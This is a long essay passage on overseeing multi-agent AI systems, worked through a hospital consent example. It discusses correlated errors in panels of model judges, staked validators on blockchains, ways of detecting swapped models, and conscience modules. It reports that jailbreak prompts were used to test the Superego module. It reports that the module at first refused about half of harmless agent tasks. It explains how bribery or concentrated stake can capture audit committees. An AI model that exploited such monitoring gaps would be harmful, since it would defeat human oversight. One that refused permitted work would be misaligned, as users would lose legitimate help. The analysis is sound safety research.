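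Independence is hard to achieve because voters often rely on the same evidence. If the scheduling agent mistakenly reports that the patient agreed, all nine agents may read that report and approve. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this creates a tension between Condorcet's conditions. Voters may be right more often than not across all cases, but cases with misleading evidence then link their errors. Within a single such case, the errors may be independent, but most voters will be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a weaker theorem that allows for this. Larger groups still do better if easy cases are at least as common as correspondingly difficult ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty.

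A standard formula expresses how much shared error reduces the value of a group. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation ρ, the effective number of voters is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine voters with ρ = 0.5, n_eff is 9 / 5 = 1.8. Adding voters hardly raises it, since n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. The formula comes from the variance of the average vote, so the average of nine such votes varies from case to case as much as the average of 1.8 independent votes would. It doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong, because that also depends on how errors cluster among three or more voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the formula to approximate majority accuracy.

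The table shows four ways in which nine voters, each wrong 20% of the time, could err.

| Pattern of errors | ρ | n_eff | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9 | 2% |
| All copy one judgment in half the cases, and judge independently in the rest | 0.5 | 1.8 | 11% |
| Each case has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution | 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Always together | 1 | 1 | 20% |

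The two middle rows have the same effective number of voters but quite different error rates.

### How often language models err together

Measurements suggest that panels of language models are much closer to the bottom of that table than to the top. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority of independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

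Choosing one model per developer did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, which is debatable for ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two voters on a task with answers fixed in advance, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

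Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used tasks closer to the hospital's problem. They had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions, which produced 174,384 votes. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation close to 1, so a panel made of copies of one model adds almost nothing over a single copy. These correlations are for an underlying score inferred from the votes, so they can't be used directly in the formula for n_eff. In Li and Hai's statistical model, if voters are each wrong 20% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of voters.

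Other kinds of task give similar results. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies predicted share prices, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, while independent voters would be expected to be right 64.9% of the time. Share prices are hard to predict, which probably makes the models fail together more often than they would on a consent form. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of grading system and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that system's confident errors. So even using a different type of judge may not make errors independent.

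Li and Hai's work also shows that a simple majority is often the wrong threshold. When wrong approvals do more harm than wrong refusals, the best rule requires more approvals than a simple majority. This applies to the hospital, where a wrongful disclosure is permanent but a wrongful refusal usually means a delay. Setting thresholds by the severity of each kind of error, and allowing for errors that agents share, reduced losses by about 16% compared with majority voting. Most of that gain came from accounting for severity.

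With nine independent voters who are each wrong 20% of the time, requiring seven approvals instead of five would cut wrongful approvals from 2% to 0.03%, but it would also block about a quarter of legitimate requests. If the voters always err together, every threshold gives the same result as asking one of them.

The hospital rarely needs agents to vote on whether a patient has consented, because an agent with access to the consent registry can check it for a valid consent covering the patient, recipient and study. Agents without access would only be guessing.

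### Agreement without moral correctness

All of these measurements require correct answers to compare the votes with. Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so nobody can measure directly how often models make the same moral error. Researchers can measure how often models agree, but agreement is weak evidence that a vote is right when the models learned from similar text.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to people and to language models. Three leading models from 2025 agreed with each other on 91.2% of judgments, compared with 88.1% for the people. In one case, a seller thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the people who judged the case found this reasonable, and all three leading models found it unreasonable. Either group, voting as a panel,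 would have been unanimous, but they would have reached opposite verdicts. The people's view isn't automatically right, since only three of them judged each case and they shared a broadly Central European background.

Voters can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. In another case, a driver says he doesn't have to pay a toll because he stole the car. The people and the models all rejected this excuse. Most of the people called it irrelevant to the toll, while the models called it morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues point out that such differences may lead to different verdicts in new cases. This is a good reason for LOKA to record the principle behind each vote, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

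Discussion before a vote can change the result without adding any evidence. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues had two or three copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds. When the dilemma was whether to harm one person directly to benefit others, all six models tested rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion than when they judged alone, though for GPT-4.1 the change was clear only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect.

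Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion can make people more competent by letting them share what they know. That argument doesn't apply to this experiment, because the copies had all read the same dilemma and had no separate evidence to share. The shift means that the hospital could get a different answer about telling the sister depending on whether its agents talk first, but it doesn't prove that the groups were wrong.

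### Voting when values differ

Another argument for voting doesn't depend on finding a correct answer. People who disagree about values may still need a joint decision, and a vote can give each of them an equal say. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the wording of a question can determine which kind of vote is appropriate. Asking whether a policy is better for patients, unlike asking which policy people prefer, suggests that there is a fact to find.

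When there are two options and the aim is fairness, there is a strong case for simple majority rule. It is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, lets one extra vote break a tie, and never counts a vote against the option it supports. LOKA's weighted voting does not treat voters alike. Giving more weight to agents with better reputations makes sense if some voters are better at finding the truth, but a good record does not entitle an agent's owner to a larger say about values. Ranjan and colleagues want the protocol to be democratic and also to favour trusted agents, but these aims conflict on questions of value.

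A fair vote also has to include the people the decision affects. The research agent and the records agent represent their owners, not the patient or the sister. If five agents run on the same model, their votes may largely reflect how one company trained it. Some decisions belong to one person, so if the patient refuses to take part in the study, a majority of agents cannot consent on the patient's behalf.

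Assigning an agent to each affected party would bring more interests into the discussion, though an agent that plays the sister can only guess at what she wants. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different parties debated ethical dilemmas. With a fixed list of actions and three rounds of debate, only 6% of debates ended in full agreement. When a moderator drafted a compromise, at least two thirds of the agents supported it in every debate, but they never fully agreed because each wanted a different change. The system recorded which parties objected and why. A genetic counsellor deciding whether to contact the sister could use such a record even if the hospital gave the agents no vote.

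## Paid auditors, stakes and shared ledgers

An agent that votes carelessly in LOKA risks little more than its reputation. Other designs require each validator to deposit money, called a stake, before it can judge anything. Validators earn fees and lose part of their stake if found dishonest, a penalty known as slashing. Their verdicts go on a shared ledger, usually a blockchain, so neither the hospital nor the institute can rewrite them later.

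A blockchain is a list of records, grouped into blocks and stored on many computers. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry produces hashes that no longer match the other copies. A blockchain can also hold smart contracts, which are programs that all these computers run in the same way. A smart contract can hold the stakes and pay or slash validators according to the recorded votes.

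### How many faulty validators a ledger can tolerate

The computers that keep a ledger have to agree on each entry even if some of them crash or tell different things to different peers. In the standard setting, where messages may take an unknown time to arrive, n validators can tolerate f such arbitrary faults only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Suppose ten hospitals and institutes keep a ledger of consents, and up to three of them may be faulty. They can't require more than seven votes for an entry, because the three faulty members may never vote. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one honest member belongs to both, and it won't vote for two conflicting entries. With nine members, three of them faulty, a group has only six, and two groups may share only the faulty three. Those three could vote with one group to record that a patient has consented and with the other to record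 that the same patient has refused.

If votes depend on stake, the limit on attackers applies to their money instead of their number, and they must hold less than a third of the total stake. An owner who poses as many voters then gains nothing without making a deposit for each one.

The bound secures agreement on a record, and it counts a validator as sound if it follows the protocol, even if its judgment is wrong. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents and blockchains, that this fits AI validators badly because even an honest one sometimes errs. If ten validators each misjudge 5% of cases independently, more than three are wrong about once in a thousand cases. If they each misjudge 30%, more than three are wrong in 35% of cases, and the ledger will record their verdict as securely as a correct one.

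### What the ledger proves about consent

Before sending the genetic test result, the records agent could put a hash of the patient's consent credential on the ledger. An auditor who later receives the credential can recompute the hash and confirm that the agent presented this exact credential at that time. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly describes the purpose of such systems as making specific claims auditable, not making trust unnecessary.

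The entry doesn't prove that the patient understood the consent form. If a clerk ticked the wrong box, the credential is still valid, and all ten validators can correctly agree that the agent presented it. The ledger also won't show a copy of the result that somebody emailed without making an entry. If the patient withdraws consent, the original consent stays on the ledger, so the records agent has to look for a later entry that cancels it.

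### Splitting a decision among auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses stakes and a ledger to audit the reasoning behind an AI system's answer. In its motivating example, a model has to use eight rules to score the stroke risk of a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. Two models reach the correct score of 2, so an audit of the final score alone would pass both. But one of them confuses his age with his weight, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test although his notes state it outright.

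TRUST audits the reasoning trace, the steps that a model writes down on the way to its answer:

1. **Split:** software divides the trace into segments on five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations such as an addition.
2. **Route:** operations go to ordinary programs, easier steps to language models, and hard or high-stakes ones to human experts.
3. **Draw:** a lottery picks a committee for each segment, and a larger stake gives an auditor a better chance.
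4. **Commit:** each auditor publishes a hash of its vote combined with a random number. This fixes the vote without revealing it, so others can't copy it.
5. **Reveal:** the auditors publish their votes and random numbers, which anyone can compare with the hashes.
6. **Count:** a segment passes if auditors with at least 66% of the committee's stake approve it, and the trace passes if enough of its segments do.

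| Auditor | Share of segments | Assumed error rate | Cost per check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 60–70% | 0% | $0.001–0.01 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Language model | 25–35% | About 5% | $0.01–0.10 | 1–5 seconds |
| Human expert | 5–10% | About 30% | $1–10 | Minutes to hours |

Huang and colleagues also assume that up to 10% of the human experts are dishonest but that none of the language models are. However, a dishonest owner could easily run a language model.

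TRUST can also audit a network of agents. It graphs which agent sent what to whom and looks for the first agent that turned good input into bad output. If the scheduling agent wrongly reports that the patient consented and the records agent then sends the file, TRUST labels the scheduling agent the root cause and the records agent's error an inherited failure. This method found the root cause in 70% of cases, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods. The "inherited" label is too lenient for the hospital, because the records agent was supposed to check the consent registry itself. TRUST would label the records agent negligent only if its role were defined as a reviewer.

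### What the guarantee covers

The statistical guarantee limits the chance that a valid trace fails its audit. If w is the weight of a segment, μ the total weight expected to pass and T the weight needed to pass, then

P(valid trace fails) ≤ exp(−2(μ − T)² / Σw²)

Suppose a trace has 20 segments of equal weight, of which 18.7 pass on average, and at least 14 must pass for the trace to pass. The chance that the trace fails is then at most 11%. With 100 segments in the same proportions, this upper bound falls below one in 50,000. The formula requires the average, μ, to exceed the threshold, T, and the segments to pass or fail independently, so it doesn't hold if auditors share errors, as panels of language models often do.

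The guarantee does not cover invalid traces that pass. A system that approved everything would satisfy it, even though wrongful approval is the error that would expose a patient's result. Under the paper's assumptions, if five experts judge a false segment, each approves it with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37, and at least four approve it 6.6% of the time.

The paper also gives the wrong probability that five experts pass a valid segment. It reports 84.7%, but its formula yields about 39%, because each expert approves with probability 0.63 and four approvals are needed. The error matters because TRUST has a stricter second condition, that every segment on the chain from the goal to the answer must pass. If two of those segments go to experts, both pass in a valid trace only about 15% of the time. The guarantee covers the weighted total but not this stricter condition. A further theorem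 extends the guarantee to all the traces in a given period, but it uses the variance where the inequality needs the sum of squared weights, so the safety margin has to be at least twice as large as the theorem requires.

Huang and colleagues calculate that suitable thresholds give an accuracy above 99.99%. In their tests on several models and benchmarks, TRUST reached 72.4%, 4% to 18% above the alternatives. There is little evidence from human auditors. In an earlier paper, also called *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), 15 students helped audit ten maths problems. The mixed system scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.77 for people alone.

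The 2026 paper also applies TRUST to agents' actions. Auditors must approve sensitive actions, such as an email to an outside recipient, before they take effect. On two agent benchmarks, this cut harmful actions from 8.2% to 0.4% and added 340 milliseconds on average. A full audit without human experts takes 7.5 seconds, so the average can be that low only if most actions skip the full audit, which the hospital couldn't allow for its outgoing health records.

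### Checking which model ran

Auditing an agent's reasoning is of little use if its owner has secretly swapped the model. In the Gaia network, people run open language models on their own computers and earn money by serving the public. The owners of more than a thousand computers, or nodes, may promise to run the same model with the same knowledge base, a collection of documents the model uses. A dishonest owner could save money by running a smaller model than promised.

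In *Trust, But Verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) propose catching such owners by comparing nodes with their peers. Validators repeatedly send the nodes questions from a set that the group's owner supplies. Another model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. Every 12 hours, a randomly chosen validator combines the results and flags nodes whose answers lie far from the rest. A flagged node could lose its rewards, its place in the group or its stake, but the paper leaves the exact penalties to the network.

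They tested the idea on three models, asking each one 20 factual questions 25 times, for a total of 1,500 answers. The average distance was 0.16 between two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and 0.31 between either of them and Meta's Llama 3.1. They report that these distances are 32 to 65 times the scatter within a model, but the ratio is 25 to 51 when calculated with the largest scatter they state, 0.0062.

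Even the corrected ratio makes the models look easier to tell apart than they are. The distance combines differences across all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is an average for one number. Across all of them, the scatter is √1536 (about 39) times larger, or roughly 0.24. A typical answer therefore lies about as far from its own model's average as two models' averages lie from each other.

Averages over many answers are more reliable. With 25 answers to a question, two nodes running the same model would differ by about 0.07 by chance, well below the distances between different models. The evidence is much weaker for knowledge bases. Yuan and colleagues tested these by giving one model articles about either Paris or London. The average distance was 0.086, close to the 0.08 or so that the scatter they report would produce by chance.

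The experiment included no dishonest node hiding among honest ones. Such a node could try to recognize the test questions and use the right model only for those. Peer comparison also needs an honest majority, because if most nodes ran the cheap model, the honest ones would be the outliers.

Xia and colleagues review three other ways to verify a computation:

- **Cryptographic proof:** the owner proves mathematically that a given model produced the output. Nobody has to trust the owner, but a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes up to 15 minutes. Another system needs 150 seconds per token, or word fragment, for a model with 8 billion, so a message of 200 tokens would take over eight hours.
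- **Challenge period:** everyone accepts the output unless somebody disputes it in time. This works for larger models but needs at least one honest challenger, and a dispute can't recall a file that has already left the hospital.
- **Protected hardware:** a chip attests to the software it runs. This is the fastest option and the most widely used, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

Knowing which model an agent runs still doesn't identify the agent, because copies of an agent share the same model hash. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the hash with a cryptographic key, a record of the agent's behaviour and a signed delegation from a responsible person. They would flag an agent whose behaviour departs from its specification, for instance if it takes 220 milliseconds to respond when its model should take under 200. Such a delay could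 mean that the model has been swapped, but a busy computer could also cause it.

### A worldwide register of agents

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, December 2024) proposed a global register called ETHOS that would combine many of these tools. It would put each agent in one of four risk tiers, based on its autonomy, the complexity of its decisions, its adaptability and its potential impact. Agents for mass surveillance would be banned. Agents for medical diagnosis would count as high risk and require audits and continuous monitoring. Customer service agents would face disclosure rules and bias checks, and personal assistants could certify themselves.

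An agent that passed its audits would receive a compliance credential that its owner couldn't transfer to another agent. Data feeds would report on its performance, and validators with stakes would check the reports. If the agent breached a standard, a smart contract could move it to a higher tier, revoke its credential or freeze it. Disputes would go to online courts with paid jurors.

The hospital's records agent would probably count as high risk because it handles medical files, but the scheduling agent looks like a personal assistant and could easily fall into the minimal tier. It would then certify itself, even though its mistaken report of consent can cause the leak.

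ETHOS would protect confidential data with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the evidence behind it. The hospital could prove that it holds a credential from the consent registry for this recipient and study without identifying the patient. The statement has to be precise enough for a computer to check. Chaffer and colleagues also want to prove that an agent meets ethical standards such as bias mitigation, but somebody would first have to turn each standard into an exact test.

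The design's audit trail works against this privacy because it would store each decision's raw input, such as medical records, in blocks that nobody can change. Storing the genetic test result there could itself violate the consent rule, and the hospital couldn't erase the result if it later had to.

ETHOS still seems to be a proposal with no public implementation. The closest system in use is ERC-8004, the public registry whose ratings proved easy to manipulate. More than 170,000 agents had registered by May 2026, but Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working address. The registry has separate parts for identity, ratings and validation. The validation part, where independent checkers would record their verdicts, had no confirmed deployment on the main networks, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered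 AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because it held so little data. Xia and colleagues count only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards for AI agents as final.

### Facts that validators can check, and moral questions they can't

Validators are most useful when a question has an answer that they can establish independently.

| Question | How validators can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
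| Who sent the request? | Verify the signature | Whoever linked the key to the institute |
| Which model ran? | Compare peers, or verify a proof or hardware attestation | An honest majority, the proof system or the chip maker |
| Has anyone altered the log? | Compare its hash with the ledger | That the log was complete and true when written |
| Did the transfer meet the formal rule? | Run the policy again on the recorded facts | The facts and the wording of the rule |

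TRUST calls an auditor's vote "correct" if it agrees with the committee's verdict, and it pays auditors or slashes their stakes on that basis. The same rule would apply to an ethical question, such as whether a hospital should tell a patient's sister about an inherited mutation. In the paper's worked example, a correct vote earns 6 units. An incorrect vote earns nothing, and an auditor with a perfect record has a 35% chance of losing 8 units for it, an average penalty of 2.8 units.

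Suppose an expert believes that telling the sister would be wrong but thinks there is an 80% chance that the committee will approve it. The expected payoffs are

Vote against: 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2.8 = −1.04

Vote in favour: 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2.8 = 4.24

The expert earns 5.28 units more by voting against their own judgment. Secret commitments don't prevent this, because the expert only has to guess what the others think. If all the experts reason this way, the verdict reflects how they expect each other to vote, and the ledger permanently records it as a consensus.

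The same incentive does less harm on factual questions. When auditors can't talk to each other, the true answer to a sum is usually the easiest one for them to agree on. TRUST can also include test questions with known answers to catch careless auditors, but the case of the sister has no known answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need adapting for ethical reasoning. A hospital that wants experts' honest opinions on such cases could pay them a fixed fee, record their disagreements, and slash their stakes only for provable misconduct such as taking a bribe.

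Stakes may not prevent bribery either. At the same rates, an auditor with a perfect record who sells one vote and ends up in the minority misses the reward of 6 units and pays an average penalty of 2.8. That loss of 8.8 units is less than the reward for two correct votes. If the briber buys enough of the committee, the false verdict becomes the consensus and the honest auditors pay the penalties. The random draw makes committee members harder to find in advance, but the stake still has to be large enough to deter lies about data as valuable as genetic data.

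### Delay, cost, privacy and concentrated stakes

Huang and colleagues put the time for an audit without human experts at 7.5 seconds, compared with 5.2 for a single language model. With human experts, an audit takes one to five minutes, and the paper's most thorough option allows up to 24 hours. The hospital can wait that long for a study visit planned days ahead, provided the audit finishes before the message goes out.

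Human experts account for nearly all of the cost. If five auditors check each of 20 segments, with 13 segments going to programs, 5 to language models and 2 to experts, the audit costs about $10 to $103 at the prices in the table above. The experts receive 97% of that. These are rough planning figures, since the paper elsewhere puts human review at $0.50 to $2.00 per segment.

To protect privacy, TRUST encrypts each segment separately and gives each auditor only their own segment and the ones directly above it. This protects the model owner's trade secrets better than it protects patients. In the heart example, a single segment can reveal that the man has diabetes, and a rare mutation might identify a patient even without a name. The hashes on the ledger can also leak information. If a test has only two possible results, anyone can hash both and see which one matches, unless the hospital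 adds a secret random number before hashing.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the trace also makes some errors harder to see. For example, one auditor may confirm that the patient's consent is valid and another may confirm that the message is addressed to the institute, while neither notices that the consent names a different institute.

Concentrated stakes are a more serious weakness because TRUST uses stake both in the lottery for seats and to weight votes. If one auditor holds 10% of all stake and 90 others hold 1% each, the large auditor gets a seat on about 42% of five-member committees. On those committees it holds 10/14, or 71%, of the stake, which is above the 66% threshold, so it can decide the cases alone. It can do this with far less than the third of total stake that the fault-tolerance bound allows attackers to hold. Huang and colleagues propose a cap on individual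 stakes, but an owner could get around it by splitting the money across several accounts. Splitting it would remove the extra voting weight but not the owner's share of the seats.

TRUST has no published figures on who holds its stake. ERC-8004 registrations offer a rough comparison, although they show who owns agents, not who holds stakes. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents on the Ethereum blockchain and 54.9% on the Base blockchain, but only 12.1% on the BNB Smart Chain.

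## Conscience modules inside a single agent

A conscience module works inside an agent, so it can stop a plan before the agent writes a message. Unlike validators, which judge the agent from outside and need evidence they can share, it needs no committee or ledger.

### Robots that checked their own plans

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the idea to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted any command that involved lethal force, put the evidence into logical form, and compared it with prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war. If the strike would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet, the governor vetoed it. Otherwise it searched for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to hit the target with the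 least harm to anyone else.

Arkin's group assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately, and their case studies supplied that information in advance. Dennis and Fisher found that the other systems they surveyed either gathered evidence in very simple ways or were given the facts. A governor for health records that assumed its information about consent was accurate would leave out the hardest part of the job.

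A later version of the governor monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease often weakens control of the facial muscles, so carers miss facial cues. The governor detects signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or a gesture. Dennis and Fisher call this ability to start an action "proactivity". The hospital would need it too, because a module that can only veto actions can stop the file from leaving the hospital but can't prompt anyone to ask the patient.

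Alan Winfield's group in Bristol instead used a consequence engine, which simulates each available action before the robot chooses one. In their experiment, a small robot headed for a target while another robot, standing in for a human, moved towards a hole. The engine scored each simulated outcome 0 if the human stayed safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If the human was equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chose as usual. Otherwise the engine kept only the actions with the lowest score for the human. Driving on would let the human fall (10) and blocking the human's path might cause a collision (4), so the robot would block the path, although its ordinary rules were to avoid collisions.

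Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) report in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the robot saved the human every time when only one was in danger. When two were in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, who moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. A module can rank the available actions correctly and still fail because none of them is good enough.

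Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the engine as a program on a grid of 25 squares, so that a model checker could examine everything the robot might do. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that no human ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it will never come to believe that the human has fallen. This held for both humans partly by luck, because whenever both were in danger at once, the hole blocked the way to one of them and the robot never had to choose.

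The guarantee depends on what the robot believes, so a similar proof for the hospital's module would not stop a file from leaving if the report of consent was false.

Simulation is also better suited to predicting whether someone will fall into a hole than to predicting what will happen once a secret is shared. Dennis and Fisher doubt that it can predict how information will spread in small groups such as families and health workers. To judge the disclosure by its consequences, the records agent would have to predict which colleagues the researchers will tell and whether the patient's sister will hear of it.

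### Turning an ethical robot against its user

In Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a humanoid robot helps a second robot, which plays a human, choose between two buttons. Only the helper knows which button wins. It predicts where the human is heading and simulates five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It then scores how desirable each outcome is for the human (q_h) and for itself (q_r), and a single line of code determines what it does with these scores.

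| Version | Score to maximize | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Points out the winning button if the human is heading for the other one |
| Competitive | q_r | Goes to the winning button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the losing button if the human is heading for the winning one |

All three versions need the same ability to predict what will help or hurt the human. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots also makes unethical ones easier to build, and that preventing misuse will require laws as well as engineering.

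This worry matters less for agents built on language models, which, even without a conscience module, know a lot about how people get hurt. The ease of the change still matters, because the institute could install a module, show it to the hospital and alter one line the next day.

### GRACE: from reasons to permitted actions

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues object to a feature of most current agents, in which a single opaque function pursues the goal and takes account of the norms at the same time. If such an agent discloses a record, nobody can tell whether it misunderstood the rule or gave it too little weight. Their design, which Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, present as a wrapper for almost any agent, divides the work among three modules:

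1. The **moral module** applies explicit rules to the situation and lists the permitted types of action, such as "protect this information".
2. The **decision-making module** contains the original agent and proposes a concrete action, such as calling a particular number.
3. The **guard** tests whether the concrete action falls under a permitted type, and blocks it if not.

A moral advisor outside the agent, such as a supervisor or an expert committee, corrects the agent's mistakes. Each correction must name the type of action the agent should have taken and the reason for it.

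Each rule is a default that holds unless a conflicting rule with higher priority applies. Jahn and colleagues illustrate the rules with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with the privacy and wishes rules and later acquires the danger rule.

| Rule | If | Then | Takes priority over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Information is private | Protect it | – |
| Wishes | The patient expresses a wish | Follow it | Privacy |
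| Danger (added later) | Harm is foreseeable | Report it | Privacy |

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. At first only the privacy rule applies, so the moral module permits only actions that protect the patient's private location. The therapist cannot send help without revealing it, so it does nothing. The guard approves because no private information is disclosed. The advisor then objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the moral module adds the danger rule and ranks it above the privacy rule.

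Next, a patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Danger overrides privacy, but nothing ranks danger against the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits both reporting the risk and respecting the request. The decision-making module has to pick one. If it decides to call for help, the guard checks the number and can reject the call if the number does not belong to an emergency service.

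Anyone can see why the therapist first stayed silent and which rule changed afterwards, which is an advantage over a single opaque function. But the original agent was left to decide whether to override the patient's wishes, and it may choose whatever best serves its goal. GRACE was meant to keep such moral decisions out of that agent's hands. The advisor can add the missing priority, but in the example does so only after the therapist has failed someone. A clinic would have to work through many invented cases before letting real patients use the system.

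The same rules cover the hospital's request. A genetic test result is private, so the records agent must protect it unless the patient wants the institute to have it. Suppose the scheduling agent mistakenly reports that the patient does. The wishes rule then overrides the privacy rule, the guard allows the transfer because sending the file is a permitted type of action, and the result leaves the hospital even though every module has followed its instructions. To prevent this, the hospital would have to rewrite the condition so that only a signed entry in the consent registry counts as the patient's wish.

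Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for language models and one for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They give no measurements for either, so it is unknown how often GRACE would stop a wrongful disclosure. They are developing a full version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance slows the agent or makes it less effective, how reliably it follows the norms, and how well it takes advice from real overseers. They expect the guard's test to be exact in some applications and only probabilistic in others.

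### The Superego agent

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) presents a module and its test results. The module is called the Superego, after Freud's term for the part of the mind that acts as a conscience. The user picks "constitutions", which are written sets of rules for things like a vegan lifestyle or suitability for schoolchildren, and sets how strictly each one applies on a scale from 1 to 5. A fixed set of rules, the universal ethical floor, is meant to hold whatever the user selects. The Superego intercepts the agent's plan, checks it against all these rules, and then allows it, blocks it, suggests a change or asks the user.

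The Superego is a language model that reads its rules as text. Those rules are like the written ban that barely reduced collusion in the simulated market, except that the Superego is a separate overseer and can stop a plan.

Watson and colleagues tested the ethical floor on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, using prompts that people had written to trick models into complying. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

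| Model | Alone | With the Superego |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 12% | about 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.025% |

The figures for GPT-3.5 come from only about 120 prompts, and those for the other models from about 4,000. A module can add little when the model already resists, as the GPT-4o row shows. Harmful answers there fell from about 28 to one, which the researchers consider a misclassification. They gave priority to these models because Claude models already resisted nearly all the prompts. The tricks were already old when the models were tested, so the results do not show how much the Superego would help a model from late 2026 against newer tricks.

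AgentHarm is closer to the hospital's problem because it gives agents tasks to carry out with tools. It also includes harmless tasks, which can be used to measure how often a module interferes with legitimate work.

| Agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 52.6% | about 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Superego | 99.4% | about 75%, later about 50% |
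| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the Superego, at first | 100% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the Superego, after tuning | 96.6% | 2.27% |

The paper's abstract reports "up to a 98.3% harm score reduction". That figure is for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentHarm, where the average harm score fell from 0.277 to 0.00473. It is not the share of harmful actions that the module blocks. The same pairing also refused at least half of the harmless tasks, and a module that refused everything would reduce the score by 100%. The abstract also reports a 100% refusal rate with Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from the version that refused about half of the harmless tasks.

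The most useful result comes from the tuned version, which missed 6 of 176 harmful tasks and refused no more harmless ones than Claude Sonnet 4 did alone. Watson and colleagues tuned it through two main rounds of edits to the Superego's written instructions, without retraining. They wrote general guidance rather than rules for particular test prompts, but they tuned and tested on the same benchmark, so error rates could be higher on unfamiliar tasks.

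One of those edits would be risky in the hospital. With this edit, the Superego would assume that a user with access to an account is authorized to use it. This prevents pointless refusals when somebody automates their own email. But the records agent has access to every patient's file, and access does not show that a patient agreed to a disclosure.

The benchmarks covered only the ethical floor, so there are no comparable figures for user-chosen constitutions, where the hospital would put its consent rule. A less formal trial suggests caution about adding many of them. When the researchers had the agent plan a picnic with 28 constitutions loaded, it referred to only a few. It also justified its plan with a "Rawlsian" and a "Trauma-Aware" constitution, neither of which existed.

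### Values trained into the model

Watson and colleagues acknowledge that, instead of adding a module, developers could train the oversight into the model itself. All the major developers already train their models to follow some set of values. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that a model should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and treat their instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value.

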